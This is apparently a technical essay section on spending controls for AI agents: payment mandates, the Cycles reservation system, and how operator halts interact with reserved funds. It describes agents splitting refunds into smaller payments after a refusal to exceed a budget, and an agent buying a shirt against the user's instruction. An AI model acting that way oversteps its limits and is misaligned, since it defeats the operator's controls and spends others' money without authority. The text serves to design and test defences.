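Whether several purchases break a ban on splitting depends on why the buyer made them separately. Suppose an employee with a $10,000 card limit buys $6,000 of chairs on Monday and $6,000 more on Thursday. She has broken the rule if the office needed $12,000 of chairs from the start, but she may not have if new staff arrived on Wednesday. An auditor has to work this out afterwards from dates, suppliers and amounts.

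A shared budget adds up all the payments for one parent action and blocks any that would take the sum over the limit, whatever the reason. But somebody still has to decide what counts as one parent action, which can be hard, as the two orders for chairs show. Refunds are easier because the returned goods already define the claim.

### What payment protocols record about the original intent

A service that receives four $450 refunds can't link them to one another unless each carries some record of the original task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same gap in shopping. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order and the payment service has a valid charge, but the instruction not to buy exists only in the records of the agent's provider.

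Luitel proposes that every request carry a task reference, an identifier for the job that contains no personal details. The agent's provider would attach it to a digitally signed record of the limits that the user approved, and the shop would check the purchase against those limits. If the agent passed the job to another agent, the second agent would have to keep the same reference and stay within the original limits. A parent action needs an identifier with the same properties. The reference only links the payments, so some service still has to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it over the limit.

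Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already records some of this information. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of payments by agents, describes the version of AP2 available in November. When a user is not present, AP2 works in two stages:

1. The user approves an "open mandate", which contains limits and names the cryptographic key that the agent must use.
2. For each purchase, the agent presents the open mandate with a signed "closed mandate". For a payment, the closed mandate fixes the payee, the amount, the means of payment and the checkout that it belongs to.

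The limits can include a total budget and a maximum number of payments, so an open mandate can work much like a parent action. If a user approved a total of $500 for hiking equipment, two $450 purchases would exceed the budget, though either one alone would not. AP2 also restricts an agent from creating a mandate that overlaps with an earlier one until it receives an error receipt, which makes it harder to spend the same allowance twice at the same time.

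AP2's current rule for the items in a checkout doesn't by itself spread one open mandate over several checkouts, even when the work is legitimately divided. A company that wants a limit for a whole batch has to define the rule and decide which program enforces it. According to Luitel, AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records. Its mandates describe purchases, so a shop's refund agent would need a comparable record of the approved return.

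A signed budget may not stop an agent from overspending through several small payments. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, one agent can give another a signed token with a budget of 50 cents. The program that verifies the token doesn't add up what the second agent has already spent. The protocol leaves that to the software that runs the agents. If that software doesn't track the total, an agent could presumably use the token for four payments of 45 cents, just as the refund agent made four payments of $450.

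### Tests of agents that split payments

No published test appears to measure how often an agent splits a payment on its own after a refusal, or to show whether Cycles would stop it. The risk is well known. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that individually valid payments can together exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing, and that several agents can divide the payments among themselves while each obeys its own rules.

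*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) includes a test in which a prompt tells the agent to break a forbidden action into small, harmless-looking steps. This kind of test can show whether a control detects a split action, but not how often agents split actions without being told to.

*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agent payments, has policies with caps of $500, $1,000 and $2,500 per payment, and one policy also has a daily cap. Under these policies, it counts a payment as a failure if the money goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list, so four payments of $450 to an approved recipient would not count as failures.

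A company can fill this gap with a small test. It could give the refund agent 100 test returns of $1,800 each, refuse every refund over $500 and count the cases in which the agent tries smaller amounts. Repeating the test with a $500 budget per case would show whether the budget prevents those smaller refunds from adding up to more than $500.

### Expiry times and overdrafts

A reservation in Cycles expires after 60 seconds unless the program sets a different time, from one second to 24 hours. The program then has a five-second grace period in which it can still settle or release the reservation. After that, the reserved money becomes available again and the server rejects any attempt to settle the reservation, according to Cycles. A worker with a longer task can keep extending its reservation, but only before it expires.

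Expiry prevents a crashed worker from blocking a budget indefinitely. That suits model fees, where a wrong release usually costs a few cents, but it can defeat the limit on a split refund:

1. A worker reserves the first $450 for the club and sends the payment.
2. The worker crashes before the answer arrives.
3. The reservation expires after 65 seconds, and the case's budget shows $500 free again.
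4. Another worker reserves $450 and sends the next part.

If both payments succeed, the club has received $900 from a $500 budget. OpenAI's controller avoids this error by keeping the money reserved and blocking the run after an interrupted call.

Cycles' Rust client creates a similar risk in its automatic mode, where it releases the reservation if the function doing the work reports an error. If that function treats a timeout from the payment service as an error, the client returns the $450 to the budget while the payment may still go through. A developer should report an error only when the payment service has confirmed that it did not pay, and otherwise manage the reservation manually. The client handles a failed settlement more carefully, by repeating the request with the same idempotency key and extending the reservation until the attempts end.

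According to Cycles, if the reservation has expired by the time the outcome is known, the operator may have to record the payment as an "event", a cost without a reservation. By default, the server rejects an event that doesn't fit the budget. In the club's case, the second $450 has used most of the $500, so the server would reject the record of the first $450 even though the shop has paid it.

Cycles lets the operator choose among three rules for such costs. Suppose a program reserved 100 units and the action cost 130:

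- The default refuses to record the cost.
- A more flexible rule records it if the budget has another 30 units free.
- The overdraft rule records it even if the budget has too little left, and the shortfall becomes debt, up to a limit.

If a budget has any debt, the server refuses new reservations from it until an operator pays the debt off. The overdraft rule therefore suits a payment that has already happened. With an overdraft limit of $450, the server could record the club's late payment and would then block further refunds for the case. The accounts would be accurate, but the shop would still have to ask for its money back.

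Costs reported late can together exceed a budget's overdraft limit. In an example from Cycles, the limit is 5,000 units and two programs each report an extra cost of 4,000 at the same time. Both costs pass because each is checked without counting the other, and the debt reaches 8,000. The developers accept this because the work is already done and leaving out its cost would make the accounts wrong. Cycles therefore checks reservations more strictly than costs reported afterwards.

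### What a halt does to reservations

When an operator halts the shoe shop at 10:05, some refunds may already have money reserved. The table shows what should happen to that money at each stage.

| Refund at 10:05 | Reservation |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | Release it |
| With a worker that has not sent the payment | Release it after the admission check stops the payment |
| Waiting to retry after a definite refusal | Release it; reserve again before the next attempt |
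| Sent, with no answer yet | Keep it until the payment service confirms the outcome |

*TrustBound* follows a similar rule. When an operator retires part of a $500 trip budget, $300 that a task has already claimed stays reserved until somebody settles it, because the work may be under way or the money already spent. Any allowance that no task has claimed returns to the budget.

The company can avoid most releases by waiting until just before each payment to reserve the money, so that queued jobs hold none of the budget. But the budget may then be empty when a job's turn comes, perhaps after the agent has told the shopper to expect her money.

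Cycles' reservations expire too quickly for a long halt. If the operator terminates the workers, they can no longer extend their reservations. With the default settings, a $450 refund that was awaiting an answer at 10:05 has nothing reserved by 10:07, although the shop may still owe the payment service the money. No refund at the shop can use that $450 during the halt, but when the operator lifts the halt at 14:05, the budget counts the $450 as available even though it may already have been spent.

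The error can occur sooner if the halt covers less work than the budget does. Suppose the operator halts only the shop's refunds, but invoices draw on the same budget. The invoice agent could then spend the $450 at 10:07.

To prevent this, a separate program that the halt doesn't stop can extend every reservation whose outcome is unknown. Each extension can last up to 24 hours, though a tenant may have a limit on the number of extensions. Cycles also has a command that lists active reservations, so an operator can see which refunds still have money reserved. During a long halt, the operator should list expired reservations too, because one of them may be for a payment request that got no response.

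Restarting a halted refund requires a new reservation with a new idempotency key in Cycles, but the payment must keep its old key at the payment service. If the worker repeats its reservation request with the old key, the Cycles server returns the original approval, even though the reserved money may have gone back to the budget hours ago. That response includes the old expiry time, so the worker can check whether the approval has expired.

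Some operators may be tempted to halt a workflow by setting its budget to zero. Suppose the shop's refund budget is $30,000, of which $12,000 is spent and $2,250 is reserved for five refunds of $450. After the change, the free amount is:

$0 − $12,000 − $2,250 = −$14,250

The server refuses every new reservation. But lowering a budget doesn't affect existing reservations, according to the allocation guide. The five workers already have their approvals, and their calls to the payment service don't pass through Cycles, so they can still pay out $2,250. The agents can also continue any work that needs no reservation, such as writing to shoppers.

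Cycles has an error code for a frozen budget, which blocks "operations" until someone unfreezes it. It is unclear from the list of error codes whether settling a reservation counts as an operation. If it does, the reservation for a refund that goes through during the freeze can't be settled and may expire.

To stop the five refunds, the workers have to check a halt flag just before they pay. A flag is also easier to undo, because the operator doesn't have to remember that the budget was $30,000.
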